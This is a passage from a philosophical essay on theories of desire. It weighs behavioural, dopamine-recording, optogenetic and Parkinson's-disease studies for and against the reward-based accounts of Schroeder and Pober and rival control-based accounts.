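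On Heyes and Dickinson's knowledge criterion, the rats' gnawing gives no evidence of a desire for an outcome, because the metal lever was not salty and pressing it had never brought salt. In this respect the rats resemble the pigeon that pecked at a signal for food. Schroeder's theory fares better here. His opponents had argued that whatever makes an outcome rewarding operates only when the outcome arrives. These rats had never experienced salt as a reward, so their attraction to the lever must have come from the same organisation that would make salt pleasant when they tasted it, and it acted before any salt came. Pober could still call the result an expected reward, but he would have to accept that an animal can expect a reward it has never had.

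### Cues that outlive their rewards

In the salt experiment, a cue's appeal changed with the value of what it predicted. In 2005, Parkinson and colleagues found that a cue could keep its appeal after its reward had lost value. They repeatedly showed rats a visual cue followed by sugar solution, then paired the sugar with lithium chloride so that the rats came to associate it with sickness. The rats still pressed a lever that produced the cue but no sugar, which they would have had no reason to do if they valued the cue only as a step toward sugar.

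Rigoli takes this to show that rats can acquire new ends. The reward function assigns a nonzero number to an end and zero to a mere means. Rigoli proposes that the cue first gains a stored value by being paired with sugar, and that this value then enters the reward function the rat uses to plan. He suggests that people might acquire much more abstract ends in this way. For example, someone who has received approval for attending religious services and wearing traditional clothes might come to value respecting tradition for its own sake. He says this last step is speculative.

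The simple learning rule can explain the experiment without any new end. Suppose the cue has a stored value of 0.8 and a reward of 0. If there is no discounting, the prediction error the first time a press produces the cue is 0 + 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of pressing rises to 0.4. The rat presses again, although its reward function has not changed. The rule also predicts that the effect will wear off, because the cue loses value each time it appears without sugar. Rigoli reports that cues do lose their power to motivate in this way. He thinks their value may survive and return in a different setting, as conditioned reactions often do, but no one has yet shown this for cues that animals work to obtain.

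Rigoli considers the objection that, by definition, a stored value cannot be part of a reward function. He replies that anyone who accepts that a reward function can be learned must also accept that it can include stored values. This reply is fair, but his conclusion is about planning, and the experiment does not show that the rats were planning to get the cue. One could test this by making the cue unpleasant while the rats are away from the lever, then checking whether they immediately press it less.

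Dayan and Berridge suggest a different reason why devaluation might fail. After long training, an animal may come to expect something less specific from a cue, such as "tasty food" rather than a particular sugar solution. They compare this to smelling cooking from the street and feeling hungry without knowing what the dish is. Illness after the sugar would lower the value of the sugar but not of tasty food in general. The rats in Parkinson's experiment might then have been pressing for a cue that still led them to expect something good, which would make the cue a means after all.

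Rescorla's 1980 work on chains of cues fits Rigoli's view better. He paired a light with food, then a tone with the light, and then devalued the food. The animals stopped responding to the light but kept responding to the tone, which had never directly preceded food. On Schroeder's theory, the rat has gained an intrinsic desire if a cue becomes a reward in itself, but it wants nothing new for its own sake if the cue only has stored value. Haas counts both states as desires.

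### Habits and planning in people

Experimenters can also look for planning without devaluing anything. Suppose a man presses one of two buttons. The left button usually leads to a red room and the right button to a blue one, but each sometimes leads to the other room. In either room he makes a second choice that may win him money. One day he presses left, happens to land in the blue room, and wins. A model-free learner will tend to press left again, because pressing left was followed by a win. A planner will press right, because that is the more reliable way to the blue room.

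The two-step choice task that Daw and colleagues published in 2011 relies on this difference. Dayan and Berridge cite it among studies of control that falls between the pure types. But inferring the type of control from the man's choices depends on what he believes about the rooms. If he has misunderstood how the buttons work, he may plan carefully and still press left. Clearer instructions could therefore make people look more like planners without changing how they learn.

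Similar doubts surround attempts to give people habits in the laboratory. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues apparently succeeded with 31 people, who pressed keys for two snacks when certain patterns appeared on a screen. Some trained for one day and others for three. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. In extinction, when pressing no longer earned snacks, the three-day group cut back less on pressing for that snack than the one-day group did.

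de Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce such an effect and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 students used foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to either wrist, with 2 practice trials per signal for one group and 33 for the other. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and watched whether the students went on protecting it. Two further experiments copied the snack study closely. In one of these, the one-day group made about 2,100 presses on average and the three-day group about 11,400, yet both groups cut back on the unwanted snack to a similar extent. The longer training did leave people more likely to say that they had pressed without having to remember to. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* likewise found that repetition made responses feel more automatic without making people less sensitive to what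 the outcome was worth.

A small difference in instructions may have affected the results. De Wit and colleagues told people at the start of every training day that they didn't have to press for a snack they didn't want. In the original study, people heard this only on the first day, so the one-day group took the test the same day they heard it and the three-day group took it two days later.

Two later teams, led by Pool and by Gera, also found no effect of longer training, but they noticed that most people in both groups hardly changed their pressing after eating their fill. They suggested that the task produces habits within a day. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected instead that many of these people still wanted the snack, because they didn't have to eat it on the spot and might have liked some for later.

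To test this, they replaced the snacks with money and devalued one outcome by turning it into a loss. One day and three days of training again gave similar results among 107 students. Of these, 71 clearly adjusted their pressing to the loss, and the other 36 adjusted less. If practice builds habits, the three-day group should have contained more of the students who adjusted less, but it had only 12 out of 52, compared with 24 out of 55 in the one-day group. The students who adjusted less also tended to rate the losing outcome as more pleasant than the others did.

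The correlation between these ratings and the change in pressing was modest, at 0.32, and the researchers had not planned the analysis. Still, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found a similar link when they reanalysed the data from both earlier teams. They accept that people have habits. In other experiments, people fell back on old responses when they had to answer very quickly, but the same people answered correctly when they had more time.

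### What behaviour can reveal

Several states could explain why a rat or a person keeps working for a devalued reward. A single test in extinction does not distinguish them, but further tests often can.

| Why it keeps working | What would reveal this |
|---|---|
| The situation triggers the action out of habit | It tastes the food again away from the lever, and still presses at the next test |
| Its record of the food's worth is out of date | It tastes the food again away from the lever, and presses less at the next test |
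| It still wants the reward | It takes the reward when someone offers it freely |
| It expects something less specific, such as any tasty food | It presses less once the whole class of foods has lost its worth |

Behaviour can therefore show whether an animal acts for an outcome, and whether it is acting on an up-to-date value for that outcome. It can also be evidence against a theory of desire that makes a definite prediction. For example, Balleine's lever-pressing experiment contradicts the view that hunger always affects food-seeking directly.

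But lever presses cannot settle whether to call the states they reveal desires. Schroeder, Pober and Butlin can agree on everything the sated rat did and would do next, and still disagree about whether it wanted the food. Lever presses alone also cannot show how the food changed the rat. A rat that stops pressing after a disappointing meal may have received a signal that lowered a stored value, as we would expect on reinforcement-based accounts, or it may have remembered that the meal was unpleasant and planned accordingly.

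## Recording and altering dopamine in the brain

Neuroscientists can record learning signals directly, so they can check whether a disappointing meal sent one through a rat's brain, which lever presses cannot show. They can also produce or suppress these signals. Their results matter a great deal to Schroeder because he identifies the human reward system with a particular circuit. It includes dopamine-producing cells in two parts of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra, and the basal ganglia, a group of structures such as the striatum. If this circuit does something other than signal reward, he has located desire in the wrong place. Pober, more cautious, leaves brain areas out of his own theory until neuroscientists settle whether the ones Schroeder names compute reward.

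### Firing that matches the learning rule

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared the firing of dopamine cells in macaque monkeys with the prediction errors that temporal-difference learning produces. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that 55 to 80% of the recorded cells behaved much as the learning rule predicts. The table shows the pattern for a monkey that has learned to expect juice after a light.

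| What happens | Error under the rule | What most of the cells do |
|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives without warning | Positive | Fire more |
| The light comes on | Positive | Fire more |
| Juice arrives after the light | About zero | Do not change |
| No juice arrives after the light | Negative | Fire less |

The bursts last a tenth or two of a second, according to *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*. Aquili (2014), in *The causal role between phasic midbrain dopamine signals and learning*, describes how the cells at first fire after the reward but, after repeated pairings of cue and reward, fire when the cue appears. The error in the worked example moved from the juice to the light in the same way.

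Researchers have since found this pattern in other species and tasks, and Dudhabhate and Costa count it among the most replicated findings in neuroscience. The pattern is clearest in cells that run from the ventral tegmental area to the nucleus accumbens, which lies in the lower part of the striatum. Dopamine cells that supply other regions often behave differently.

If these cells signal prediction errors, their firing is neither the reward nor the desire. For Schroeder, the desire is the organisation that lets juice contribute to the signal. Dudhabhate and Costa mention that when experimenters devalue one particular reward, the dopamine response to it falls immediately. This helps Schroeder's account, because the cells' input about reward seems to reflect what the reward is worth now, as it would if it came from an organisation that changes with hunger.

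### Producing learning with a laser

Recordings show only that dopamine firing accompanies learning. *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* (Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues, 2013) tested whether the firing causes learning, using an effect called blocking. Rats first learned that they could get sugar solution from a port while a sound was playing. Then, for four days, a flashing light accompanied the sound, and the rats got the same sugar as before. Rats normally learn little about the light because the sound already predicts the sugar, so there is no prediction error to learn from.

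Steinberg and colleagues used optogenetics to supply the missing signal. They genetically altered the rats' dopamine cells to respond to laser light, and delivered the light through a fibre in the brain for one second as the sugar arrived. One control group had the laser but not the altered cells, and another received the stimulation between trials. The next day, the flashing light appeared alone, without sugar. The first time it appeared, the rats that had received stimulation with their sugar spent more time at the port than either control group. Over all three presentations, the difference was only a trend.

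A second set of experiments gave stronger results. When the researchers replaced the sugar with water or withheld it, control rats soon lost interest in the port, but rats whose dopamine cells were stimulated when the sugar was due kept returning. Some of the difference lasted into the next day, when there was no stimulation.

To check whether the laser had made the sugar better, Steinberg and colleagues paired stimulation with one of two flavours of sugar solution. The rats did not come to prefer that flavour. The stimulation therefore seems to have changed what the rats learned without changing how good the sugar was to them.

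This supports Schroeder's claim that dopamine drives reward-based learning. The same rats would also poke their noses into a hole to turn on the laser, which is a strange case for his theory. Schroeder thinks a desire involves a representation of the thing desired, and the laser activates the dopamine cells without any such representation. He can therefore deny that the rats intrinsically desired the stimulation, but they were certainly trying to get it. A control-based theorist would ask whether the rats knew what their nose-pokes did.

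### Liking, learning and wanting

Until the late 1980s, most psychologists and neuroscientists thought that dopamine produced pleasure. Roy Wise proposed that people experience dopamine signals as euphoria and "yumminess". Kent Berridge recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that he and his colleagues believed this too, until their own experiments on rats changed their minds.

Those experiments measured a rat's immediate reactions to tastes. A rat licks its lips at sugar and gapes at something bitter, and Berridge treats such reactions as signs of "liking". According to *Deep Brain Stimulation for Obesity*, destroying up to 99% of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and striatum did not reduce liking reactions to sweet tastes. But dopamine does affect how hard animals try. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* cites studies in which raising dopamine made rats run more eagerly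 toward sweet rewards and work harder for food, while blocking it had the opposite effect.

Berridge and Terry Robinson therefore separate three things that "reward" runs together:

- "Liking" is the pleasure an animal gets from a reward.
- Learning is its coming to associate the reward with cues and actions.
- "Wanting", in their technical sense, is incentive salience, the pull that the reward or its cue exerts.

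A man who smells fresh bread and finds himself crossing the road feels this pull. His plan to buy a house next year may involve little of it, so the technical term is narrower than the everyday word.

Berridge argues that dopamine carries incentive salience. According to *Activation instead of blocking mesolimbic dopaminergic reward circuitry is a preferred modality*, he holds that dopamine is necessary for normal "wanting" but neither necessary nor sufficient for learning. The best evidence that learning does not require dopamine comes from mice genetically unable to make it. *Dopamine in the Brain* describes how Siobhan Robinson and colleagues tested these mice in a T-maze, a runway that ends in a choice between left and right. Those given L-dopa, a drug the body turns into dopamine, did about as well as normal mice. Without it they hardly sought rewards, so a simple test could not show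 whether they had failed to learn where the food was or just failed to go there.

The researchers got around this by giving the mice caffeine, which made them active without restoring their dopamine. The mice explored the maze on caffeine and received L-dopa on a later day. They then showed that they knew where to find the food, although they had learned this with no dopamine in their brains. The researchers concluded that mice need dopamine to seek rewards, but not to like them or learn about them.

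Berridge's claim that dopamine is not sufficient for learning is harder to maintain. He made it in 2007, six years before Steinberg and colleagues published their experiments. He could answer that the laser gave the flashing light incentive salience, so the light itself attracted the rats. Steinberg and colleagues allow that dopamine may make cues desirable in their own right. But the stimulated rats still behaved differently a day after the laser was off, so they had learned something, even if it was an attraction to the light.

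### Whether one signal can do both jobs

At first sight, the results from the mice support control-based accounts. Without dopamine, the mice could learn about food and presumably liked it, but they had no tendency to go and get it. Anscombe's sign of wanting was missing until the dopamine was replaced. If dopamine is the basis of desire in the brain, the function of desire seems to be to get animals to act.

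Arpaly and Schroeder can answer that learning from reward is different from learning a fact. A mouse may learn which arm of the maze has food much as a boy learns a date in history. The T-maze would then show that animals can learn facts about food without dopamine, but leave open whether they can learn from reward without it.

They can also say that one signal both reinforces and guides action, as in Schroeder's own model of the brain. A dopamine burst when the light comes on can strengthen whatever led to the light and also make the rat more likely to approach the lever.

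Later recordings show how hard it is to separate these two roles. In 2013 researchers found that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. This looks like motivation, since a fully expected reward should produce no error. But Dudhabhate and Costa point out that a small change to the learning model produces the same ramp. Suppose the value of each position rises more steeply as a rat nears food, from 1 to 4 to 9 to 16. Without discounting, the errors between one position and the next are 3, 5 and 7, so the error signal also climbs, although nothing unexpected has happened.

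The mouse experiments also don't show that desires are located in the dopamine system, since desires located elsewhere might still need dopamine to produce action. A mouse without dopamine may still want food, in the sense that it has the standing state that would normally send it to the food. Pober compares this to a light bulb that is in place while the electricity is off. Both Schroeder and his opponents can accept that the mouse still wants food in this sense.

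Incentive salience also doesn't fully match the kind of control that Heyes and Dickinson had in mind. A cue can attract an animal, as the salt lever did, even if the animal has no idea what its action will achieve. Berridge's evidence connects dopamine with getting animals to act, but much less clearly with their acting on knowledge of the results.

### Looking back from the reward to its cause

Berridge accepts that something in the brain learns to predict reward but denies that this learning needs dopamine. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) raise a newer challenge, about the kind of learning involved, in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. They argue that dopamine helps animals work out what causes rewards by looking back from each reward to what came before it.

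Suppose a tone sounds ten times and a drop of juice follows every time. Looking forward, the chance of juice after the tone is 100%. Looking back, the tone came before 100% of the juice. Now suppose the experimenter adds 30 drops of juice without the tone. Looking forward, the chance of juice after the tone is still 100%, but looking back, the tone came before only 10 of the 40 drops, or 25%.

Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests for which the two theories predict different results, and measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of mice, where the evidence for prediction errors is strongest. In the simplest test, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar solution at random times, on average 12 seconds apart. The prediction-error theory predicts that the dopamine response to the sugar will be greatest at first and shrink a little as the mice come to expect sugar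 in that place. Instead, the response grew in every mouse. The mice had licked eagerly from the first drop, so they were not simply learning to like sugar.

In another test, the researchers stopped giving sugar after a tone that it had always followed. The mice soon stopped licking when they heard the tone, but the tone still triggered a dopamine response. When the researchers instead kept giving sugar after the tone and added unannounced sugar, as in the example with the 30 drops, the dopamine response to the tone faded faster. Jeong and colleagues' theory predicts both results. In their theory, animals learn by looking back from rewards, so they learn nothing about the tone when there are no rewards.

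They concede that temporal-difference learning might fit their data under some other assumption about how animals divide time into states. Qian and colleagues found such an assumption in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025). They too gave mice extra rewards. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less after the original cue and their dopamine response to it shrank. When a different cue announced the extra rewards, neither the licking nor the dopamine response to the original cue changed. In both cases the original cue preceded a smaller share of all the rewards, so the looking-back theory seems to predict a decline in both cases. Temporal-difference models can explain the results if they represent the time between trials in a suitable way. Unannounced rewards can make waiting more valuable, so that the cue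 improves the mouse's prospects by less. If the cue has a value of 0.9 and the value of waiting rises from 0 to 0.4, the error at the cue falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

Defenders of the causal theory have replied. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, from January 2026, suggests that mice may treat two cues for the same reward as roughly equivalent. If so, an extra reward with its own cue would still count as preceded by "some such cue", and the original association would survive. In an earlier study, *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies*, Garr, Cheng and colleagues (2023) taught rats that two cues led to two different foods, then also gave one of the foods for free. The rats became less inclined to approach after the cue for that food. A general rise in the value of waiting would not by itself explain why the response to that particular cue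 weakened. The rat study is not independent support, though, since Jeong and her senior colleague Vijay Namboodiri worked on it.

Burke, Taylor and colleagues, from the same laboratory, trained some mice with about a minute between trials and others with about ten minutes (*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, 2026). The first group needed an average of 94 pairings of tone and sugar before they licked in anticipation, and the second needed fewer than 9. Dopamine responses to the tone appeared after about 36 pairings in the first group and 4 in the second. Both groups therefore took about the same total time to learn, and the extra trials, nine-tenths of the first group's total, apparently did not speed up learning.

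A standard model can match these figures by giving the second group a learning rate ten times as high. But the model doesn't predict this difference, whereas the looking-back theory predicts that learning from each reward will depend on the time since the last one.

The dispute is unresolved, but its outcome matters to theories of desire. If Jeong and colleagues are right, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. The animal then learns what leads to what, which is the knowledge that Heyes and Dickinson require for goal-directed action. This looks less like Arpaly and Schroeder's example of learning from reward, in which a boy learns to speak more in class. Jeong and colleagues also count punishments among the events whose causes an animal should learn. In that case, a dopamine signal could not by itself make something a reward, because a painful shock might produce one too.

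### How much to learn, and which action to repeat

The usual hypothesis is that dopamine supplies the error in the learning rule. Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023) propose in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* that dopamine supplies something closer to the learning rate, *a*. On their proposal, dopamine sets how much an animal learns from an event, while other signals determine what the animal learns.

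Coddington and colleagues gave thirsty mice sweetened water shortly after a tone and filmed them as they became quicker at collecting it. The mice improved both by preparing for the water, for instance by licking in advance, and by reacting faster when it came. The researchers modelled this learning as direct changes to the policy, with no stored prediction of reward in between. Their model behaved most like the mice when a dopamine-like signal set the size of each change, and matched them less well when the same signal served as the error.

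In a comparison of only nine mice, the size of a mouse's dopamine response to water in the first 100 trials was related to how quickly it collected water hundreds of trials later, but not to how strongly its dopamine cells came to respond to the tone. Stimulating dopamine cells at strengths matched to natural responses also had several effects that the model predicted but an account based on learning reward values did not.

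A learning-rate signal would be an odd basis for a theory of desire, because it affects how much an animal learns from an outcome without indicating whether the outcome was good. If that is dopamine's role, Schroeder has to look for desire in the signals that distinguish getting the water quickly from getting it slowly.

Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a dopamine signal that drives learning without tracking reward. Mice heard a burst of mostly high or mostly low tones and had to respond by going to a port on the left or right. Dopamine in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, looked like a reward prediction error. In the tail of the striatum, toward the back of the brain, dopamine rose when the mice turned toward the side opposite the recording site, and it did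 not depend on whether the reward was larger or smaller than expected.

This second signal shrank as the mice learned, then grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound and the mice made a familiar turn in response. Greenstreet and colleagues call it an *action prediction error*, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the situation predicted that action. If a mouse turns left after a sound that predicted that turn with a strength of 0.5, the error is 0.5. After many left turns in response to that sound, the prediction might be 0.9 and the error only 0.1. Each error strengthens the link between the sound and the turn, whether or not the turn was rewarded.

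Stimulating dopamine in the tail while the mice were choosing gradually biased them toward the choice they had been making. If the stimulation were rewarding, one would expect the mice to prefer the place where they received it, but they did not. In simulations, a learner with only this signal never mastered the task, because it repeated its early guesses. A learner with both signals did better than one with the reward signal alone. It learned from reward which turn to make, and repetition then made the turn reliable. The mice followed a similar course. Switching off cells in the tail had little effect early in training but a large effect once the mice were choosing well.

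This may be how the heavily trained rats in Adams's experiment came to press a lever for food they no longer wanted. It also makes Radioman more biologically realistic. A creature with only an action prediction error would tend to repeat whatever it had done before in the same situation, and would see no point in it. Arpaly and Schroeder can say that this creature wants nothing, since the signal does not respond to anything as a reward. But they then have to distinguish dopamine signals by what they respond to, because being carried by dopamine and changing later behaviour is not enough to make something a reward signal.

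### Surprises that are worth nothing

Dopamine also responds to surprises that involve neither reward nor the animal's own movement. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, used sensory preconditioning. In this procedure, rats might first learn that a light comes before a tone, before either has been paired with reward. Later they learn that the tone comes before food, and finally the experimenters test how the rats respond to the light. Dopamine in two parts of the striatum tracked errors in predicting neutral cues as well as reward.

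Experiments that alter dopamine support the same conclusion. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020), Melissa Sharpe and colleagues stimulated dopamine cells while rats were learning which events went together. The stimulation helped the rats connect a cue with what followed it, but the cue did not gain any value of its own. In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning* (2022), Seitz, Hoang and colleagues presented a cue just after a reward. Rats normally learn about such a cue, but suppressing dopamine between the reward and the cue prevented this learning.

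These results suggest another reading of Steinberg and colleagues' experiment. The laser stimulation may have led the rats to learn that the flashing light goes with sugar, and they may then have gone to the port because they wanted sugar.

They also create a dilemma for anyone who defines a reward by the dopamine signal it triggers. If every dopamine error counts, a rat surprised by a meaningless tone has been rewarded by the tone, and so must have wanted it. If only some errors count, the theory needs a way to pick them out. Arpaly and Schroeder could most naturally count only the errors that strengthen behaviour because of how good the outcome is. That excludes the tone, but it relies on the idea of a good outcome to identify reward signals, which were supposed to explain what makes an outcome good for the animal.

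### Whether desire needs dopamine

Neuroscientists who examine dopamine in different parts of the striatum have found that its signal is more like jade, a name for two different minerals, than like water, which is a single substance. If the natural-kind method requires giving up an idea, it is probably that of a single dopamine signal rather than that of desire. Schroeder could reasonably identify the reward system with the pathway to the nucleus accumbens, where prediction errors are clearest. But Jeong and Coddington and their colleagues also made their recordings there, so his theory would depend on the outcome of those disputes.

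Pober's version is somewhat easier to defend. Bursts at the light and ramps on the way to food occur early enough to help an animal get what it wants, and both fit a theory on which desire is expected reward. But if the causal theory is right, the burst at the light would be a judgement that the light has become worth explaining, rather than an expectation of reward. Pober could look for expected reward elsewhere in the brain, since he has not committed himself to a location, but his method requires him to find it somewhere.

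These findings could not refute control-based theories in the way they could refute Schroeder's, because control-based theorists do not define desire by dopamine. Dopamine would contribute to control whether it makes cues attractive, teaches an animal what leads to what, or strengthens a useful routine. The findings do count against treating control as one thing. An animal may go to the same port because a cue attracts it, because it knows what the action will bring, or because it has a habit of turning left, and only the second clearly involves pursuing an outcome.

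Dudhabhate and Costa remark that dopamine is a neurotransmitter like any other, and that it would be natural for it to have different functions in different systems. Similarly, Anscombe's shopper and detective could have written their lists with the same pen, even though one list guides the shopping and the other records it.

A reward theorist can accept this point and define the reward system by what it does, as Pober does, leaving neuroscientists to find which cells do this in which animals. The theory would then apply to creatures that have no dopamine. It would also lose some of its support, because dopamine was Arpaly and Schroeder's evidence that the familiar effects of desire have a single cause. If several signals produce those effects, Arpaly and Schroeder need some other reason to think that the signal that produces learning is the desire and the one that produces movement is only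 its effect.

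## Parkinson's disease and addiction

Parkinson's disease kills dopamine cells in both of the midbrain areas that Schroeder assigns to the reward system. Patients take levodopa (L-dopa) or dopamine agonists, which are drugs that act on the same receptors as dopamine. Researchers can compare patients on and off this medication to see whether it changes how they learn from rewards, how they pursue them, or both. Addictive drugs also act on the dopamine system, and philosophers disagree about whether the resulting urges are desires.

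### Learning from good and bad outcomes

In *By Carrot or by Stick* (2004), Frank, Seeberger and O'Reilly reported an experiment in which patients repeatedly chose between two Japanese characters and then saw the word "Correct!" or "Incorrect". In the easiest pair, character A was correct on 80% of trials and character B on the other 20%. A patient who comes to pick A may have learned that A is good or that B is bad. To tell which, the researchers then paired each character with others and gave no feedback. Choosing A in these new pairs indicated learning from good outcomes, and avoiding B indicated learning from bad ones.

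Patients on medication were better at choosing A, and patients off it were better at avoiding B. Frank and colleagues had predicted this from a model of the basal ganglia. In the model, a rise in dopamine after a good outcome strengthens a "Go" pathway for the chosen action, and a dip after a bad outcome strengthens a "NoGo" pathway. Medication keeps dopamine high, which helps patients learn from good outcomes but prevents the dips they need to learn from bad ones.

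The groups were very small. After excluding people who failed the easiest pair in the test, the researchers had nine patients on medication and nine off it. The overall pattern was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but neither half was significant alone. A second task, with 17 patients on medication and 8 off it, gave a similar pattern.

The result seems to support Schroeder's view, since the drug appears to change what people learn from reward. But each patient was either on medication for both the training and the test or off it for both, so the drug might have affected only the choices in the test.

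### Learning or choosing

Shiner and colleagues (2012), in *Dopamine and performance in a reinforcement learning task*, separated medication's effect on learning from its effect on later choices by leaving an hour between learning and test, so that patients could learn off medication and take the test on it. Patients chose correctly more often when they were on medication during the test, but being on it during learning made no difference. Brain scans during the test showed that activity in the nucleus accumbens and part of the frontal cortex tracked the learned values only in patients on medication.

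Smittenaar and colleagues (2012), in *Decomposing effects of dopaminergic medication in Parkinson's disease on probabilistic action selection*, removed reward from the learning stage. According to *Effects of dopamine on reinforcement learning and consolidation in Parkinson's disease* (Grogan, Tsivos and colleagues, 2017), each choice produced one of two shapes, which meant nothing to the patients at the time. Smittenaar's team told them only after training that one shape stood for winning money and the other for losing it. The 18 patients were still faster and more accurate at choosing the most profitable option when they took the test on medication.

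The drug can't have strengthened learning from reward here, because neither shape was yet worth more than the other. The patients had learned which choices led to which shapes, and later combined this with what the shapes were worth. Heyes and Dickinson require this combination of knowledge and value for goal-directed action, and the drug improved it. Schroeder can accept this, since in his model dopamine also helps to select movements. He would have to say that the drug helps patients act on their desire for money without making the desire stronger. That seems right, because nothing suggests that the patients came to care more about money.

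Neither finding is secure. Grogan and colleagues ran three experiments, each with 18 patients, and found no effect of medication on choosing A or avoiding B. The third was meant to copy Frank's task exactly, but its patients chose little better than chance, so it could hardly have revealed a difference. In the first experiment, medication during learning seemed to help patients remember over the next 24 hours what they had learned. Dopamine might therefore affect how the brain stores learning, as well as learning itself or later choice. *Levodopa does not affect expression of reinforcement learning in older adults* also reports no effect on choice, though its task, unlike Shiner's, included punishments.

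Pooling studies has not resolved the matter. *Disrupted reward processing in Parkinson’s disease and its relationship with dopamine state* found only four studies that compared learning in the same patients on and off medication. Together they showed no significant difference, but four small studies could easily miss one. The task may also be unreliable. Grogan and colleagues mention a study in which many "positive learners" had become "negative learners", or the reverse, when retested after seven or eight weeks.

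Even a large and reliable effect would be hard to interpret, because medication changes more than one thing. *Role of dopamine and clinical heterogeneity in cognitive dysfunction in Parkinson's disease* (2022) discusses the "overdose hypothesis", on which a dose that corrects the shortage in badly damaged areas gives too much dopamine to healthier ones. Medication also seems to change learning more in patients with worse depressive symptoms (Sayali, Helmich and Cools, 2021). *Dopamine depletion in Parkinson's increases directed but not random exploration* reports that patients short of dopamine deliberately explore more often, which could lower a patient's winnings even if he learns normally and wants the money as much as ever. Patient studies can therefore show that a drug changed someone's choices, but they cannot isolate one dopamine signal and show that it is the desire.

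### Caring about something without pursuing it

Many people with Parkinson's disease develop apathy, a loss of motivation. *Understanding disrupted motivation in Parkinson's disease through a value-based decision-making lens* (Le Heron, Morris and Manohar, 2025) connects this apathy with the brain systems for goal-directed behaviour. A retired man with apathy who has always loved his garden might still be upset when frost kills the tomatoes and glad when his daughter waters them. But he no longer tends them himself, although he can walk to the garden.

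If desire is a disposition to act, a gardener with Parkinson's disease who stops tending his tomatoes seems to have stopped wanting them to do well. A control-based theorist could reply that he still has the disposition but the disease is blocking it, just as packing keeps a glass from breaking even though the glass is still fragile. This reply would be plausible if a dose of levodopa got him gardening again within the hour, since he would have had no time to acquire a new interest in tomatoes.

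Le Heron and colleagues study apathy by asking how people weigh the rewards of an action against its drawbacks. Suppose healthy tomatoes used to be worth 10 to the man, and the effort of looking after them counted as 4 against that. He will now stay indoors if the tomatoes' worth has fallen to 3, or if the effort now counts as 11. From outside, the two cases look the same. A control-based theorist who identifies desire with the worth of an outcome can say that his desire has weakened only in the first case.

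Schroeder can say the man wants the tomatoes to do well as long as their success still contributes to reward signals. His gladness is some evidence that it does, since Schroeder regards pleasure as an effect of the reward system. But the disease kills the cells that send these signals. While some survive, Schroeder can place the desire in whatever drives those cells and treat the disease as damage to its output. If none survived, the man would be like the woman who lost her reward signal, and Schroeder would have to deny that he wanted anything for its own sake, however upset he was about the frost.

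Pober might describe the man differently. *Reward insensitivity differentiates apathy from depression in Parkinson's disease* (Muhammed, Ben Yehuda and colleagues, 2016) measured how people's pupils responded to upcoming rewards, and concluded that insensitivity to reward may underlie apathy but not depression, and that medication can make patients more sensitive. If a weak response to a coming reward reflects a low expected reward, Pober should say that the man wants less than he used to, while Schroeder can say that he wants just as much. Both descriptions have some appeal, since it is natural to say that he still cares about his garden but no longer wants to work in it. This resembles Pineda-Oliva's distinction between a lasting liking and the desires it produces.

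Severe Parkinson's disease also bears on whether a judgement about what is best can move someone without a desire. Schroeder (2016), in *The Causal Map and Moral Psychology*, imagines Farhad, who judges it best to raise his hand to vote for a strike, and raises it. A patient with very little dopamine may make the same judgement but be unable to raise his hand.

Schroeder interprets dopamine activity as expressing changes in how far a person's intrinsic desires seem to be satisfied, so the patient lacks something that desire normally contributes. But the patient's difficulty fits equally well with a rival interpretation Schroeder mentions, that dopamine activity is itself a judgement about what is best to do.

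### Gambling on dopamine drugs

Treatment can also make patients pursue rewards excessively. Some patients on dopamine drugs begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. Others take far more medication than they need, a condition called dopamine dysregulation syndrome. *Human moral decision making through the lens of Parkinson's disease* associates these problems with overactive dopamine and greater sensitivity to reward, and reports that patients with these problems deceive people more often than patients without them.

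Suppose a woman who never cared about gambling starts taking a dopamine agonist and soon spends every afternoon at the slot machines. She hides money from her husband and finds another arcade when the first one bans her. When her doctor lowers the dose, she loses interest. Control-based theorists will say that she wanted to gamble on the higher dose, since she pursued gambling so flexibly.

Schroeder's answer depends on how the drug works. If it makes her brain respond to a win with a larger reward signal, it has given her a desire or strengthened one. If it stimulates her dopamine receptors regardless of what she is doing or thinking, it is more like the laser in Steinberg and colleagues' experiments, and some of what drives her to the arcade is not desire.

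Testing how such patients learn might help decide between these. *Disrupted reward processing in Parkinson's disease and its relationship with dopamine state* covers 16 studies of learning in patients with and without psychiatric symptoms, most of them about compulsive behaviours like hers. A pooled analysis of nine found no significant difference between the two groups. This would be expected if the drugs mainly affect pursuit, but it is weak evidence, because learning to choose between symbols in a laboratory may have little to do with learning to love slot machines.

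### A drug that never disappoints enough

Pober, like Arpaly and Schroeder, holds that addiction affects expected reward, not received reward. On this view, an addict's reward system keeps overestimating how much reward the drug will bring. The evidence comes from a 1998 paper by Berridge and Robinson, who do not think that the brain structures involved compute either quantity. Pober acknowledges this and says he is "translating" their conclusion into a framework closer to Roy Wise's.

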